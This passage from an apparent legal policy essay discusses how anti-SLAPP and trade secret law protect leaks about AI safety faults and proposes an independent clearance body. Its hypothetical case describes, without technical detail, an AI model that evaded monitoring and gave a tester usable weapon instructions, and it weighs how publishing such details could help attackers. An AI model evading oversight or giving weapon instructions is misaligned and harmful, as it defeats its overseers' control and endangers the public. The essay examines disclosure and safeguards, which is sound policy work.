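Governments have been slow to implement the Anti-SLAPP Directive, which they had to transpose by 7 May 2026. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) lists only seven of the 26 participating countries as having finished: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. Hungary had apparently not begun. In July the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against 14 countries, including Germany, Italy and Ireland, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement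 Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). Ireland's delay matters for AI leaks because several American AI companies have their European subsidiaries there.

Some governments have also done the minimum to implement the anti-SLAPP directive. The Dutch bill covered only security for costs. France acted by government decree, and *Transposition de la directive anti-SLAPP en droit français* (Granchet, 2026) describes the disappointment of free speech advocates. In November Justin Borg-Barthet, a law professor at Aberdeen, told members of the European Parliament that several countries had adopted "only minimal compliance measures" (Scottish Legal News, *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*).

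Campaigners mainly object that the directive covers only cases with cross-border implications, which the press freedom organisation ECPMF puts at 8.5 per cent of European SLAPPs. Germany's bill excludes purely domestic cases, a limit the judges' association, the Deutscher Richterbund, welcomed. Belgium's new law, in force since June 2026, also applies to domestic cases, according to a lawyer's comment on Kruger (2026), in *SLAPP-Directive implemented in Belgium*.

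This gap matters less for AI leaks than for most reporting. A case counts as cross-border unless both sides are based in the court's own country and everything else relevant to the dispute is there too. A lawsuit by an American company against a German newspaper would easily qualify, and one by the company's German subsidiary probably would too if the dispute concerned a model tested in California.

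More importantly, the directive does not treat a well-founded claim as abusive. The engineer in version A broke the confidentiality agreement, so a court could not dismiss the company's contract claim as manifestly unfounded. A publisher that left out the technical passage has a better chance of dismissal, but a judge may still want evidence before deciding whether an exception in trade secret law applies. The directive helps most when a company exaggerates its claim, since under its preamble even a claim with some merit can be abusive if the claimant demands a manifestly excessive amount. The directive does not cover arbitration or criminal cases, so it would not have helped against an arbitration like the one Meta brought over Sarah Wynn-Williams's memoir.

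Companies worry that judges will throw out genuine claims before hearing the evidence. The directive limits early dismissal to manifestly unfounded claims and guarantees a right of appeal, which addresses this worry reasonably well. In leak cases, the greater danger is that judges will be too cautious to dismiss claims early.

In the United States, many states have anti-SLAPP laws, and California's lets defendants ask for early dismissal and recover their legal fees if they win. But the federal appeals court for California does not apply that law to federal claims, so a company can avoid it by suing only under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. A federal anti-SLAPP law could cover those claims. The UK's provisions, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, cover only disclosures about economic crime, so they would rarely apply to reports of a safety fault.

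### An independent body that can clear a disclosure

The Law Commission also recommended an independent commissioner, to whom public servants and civilians could report wrongdoing involving official secrets. The commissioner would investigate and decide how much of the result to disclose, as SCL's *Law Commission issues final report on protection of official data* explains. Public servants would keep a public interest defence as a last resort.

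An equivalent body for AI could receive the engineer's whole report, ask the company for the remaining test data, and publish the finding without the technical passage or the users' conversations. If the law protected anyone who published a version the body had cleared, the engineer and the reporter would know before publication whether they were protected. None of the other proposals achieves this. Keller and Aplin would also rather give independent third parties a role in AI transparency than create exceptions in trade secret law.

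Beri and Baker recommend a whistleblower office for the AI industry that would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report. They also propose paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 per cent that American financial regulators offer. These payments would not help an engineer whose employer broke no law, because there would be no penalty to share. An office that enforces rules also has no obvious reason to publish information about dangers that break no law, so the law creating it would have to require this.

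The main objection is that such a body could become a censor. Officials might side with the companies, or hold a file for months while people kept using the model. In the United States, a law requiring journalists to get clearance before publishing would be a prior restraint and almost certainly unconstitutional.

Clearance should be optional. A publisher who obtained it would have immunity, and one who did not could still rely on the ordinary defences. The law should also set a short deadline for the clearance body to decide. If the body missed it, the engineer could go to the press with the same protection as if it had agreed. A refusal would be harder to handle because the company would quote it in court. The body should therefore have to give reasons for each passage it wanted to withhold, so that a judge could disagree with some of them. Even then, a body without enough technical staff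 would tend to refuse whatever it did not understand.

### Information that helps attackers

Every proposal faces a security objection. A description of how a model evaded monitoring could show a user how to produce the same behaviour deliberately, or save a rival months of research. It could also enter the training data of later models. A court cannot undo any of this by awarding damages. Even disclosing only that the model evaded monitoring alerts attackers to a weakness worth looking for.

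The strongest reply is that the public rarely needs the dangerous details. Readers can understand that a model evaded monitoring, and that managers knew, without learning how it did so. A newspaper could report that a model gave a tester usable instructions for making a weapon without publishing the instructions. A defence could exclude anything that would give an attacker substantial practical help, however important the rest of the document was.

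A leaked document may contain a dangerous passage that neither the engineer who leaked it nor the reporter recognises. An ordinary-looking log entry, for example, could reveal how a monitoring system works. Reporters should be able to have an outside expert check the document without exposing the expert to legal claims. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive already covers people who assist with a publication, but defences to trade secret and confidentiality claims would need to cover them expressly.

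Publishers can also delay a report to give an AI company time to repair its monitoring. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public, and a publisher could set a shorter period. Delay works only if the company intends to fix the problem. In the hypothetical leak, the company had already released the model knowing about the fault, so a long delay would mostly protect it.

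Companies can also use security as an excuse for secrecy, since almost any document about an AI system might help an attacker. A company should have to identify the passage it considers dangerous and explain, to a judge in private if necessary, how an attacker could use it. The publisher could then remove that passage and print the rest. In a few cases the finding will be inseparable from the dangerous detail, and the publisher will have to wait for a fix or accept that the defence does not apply.
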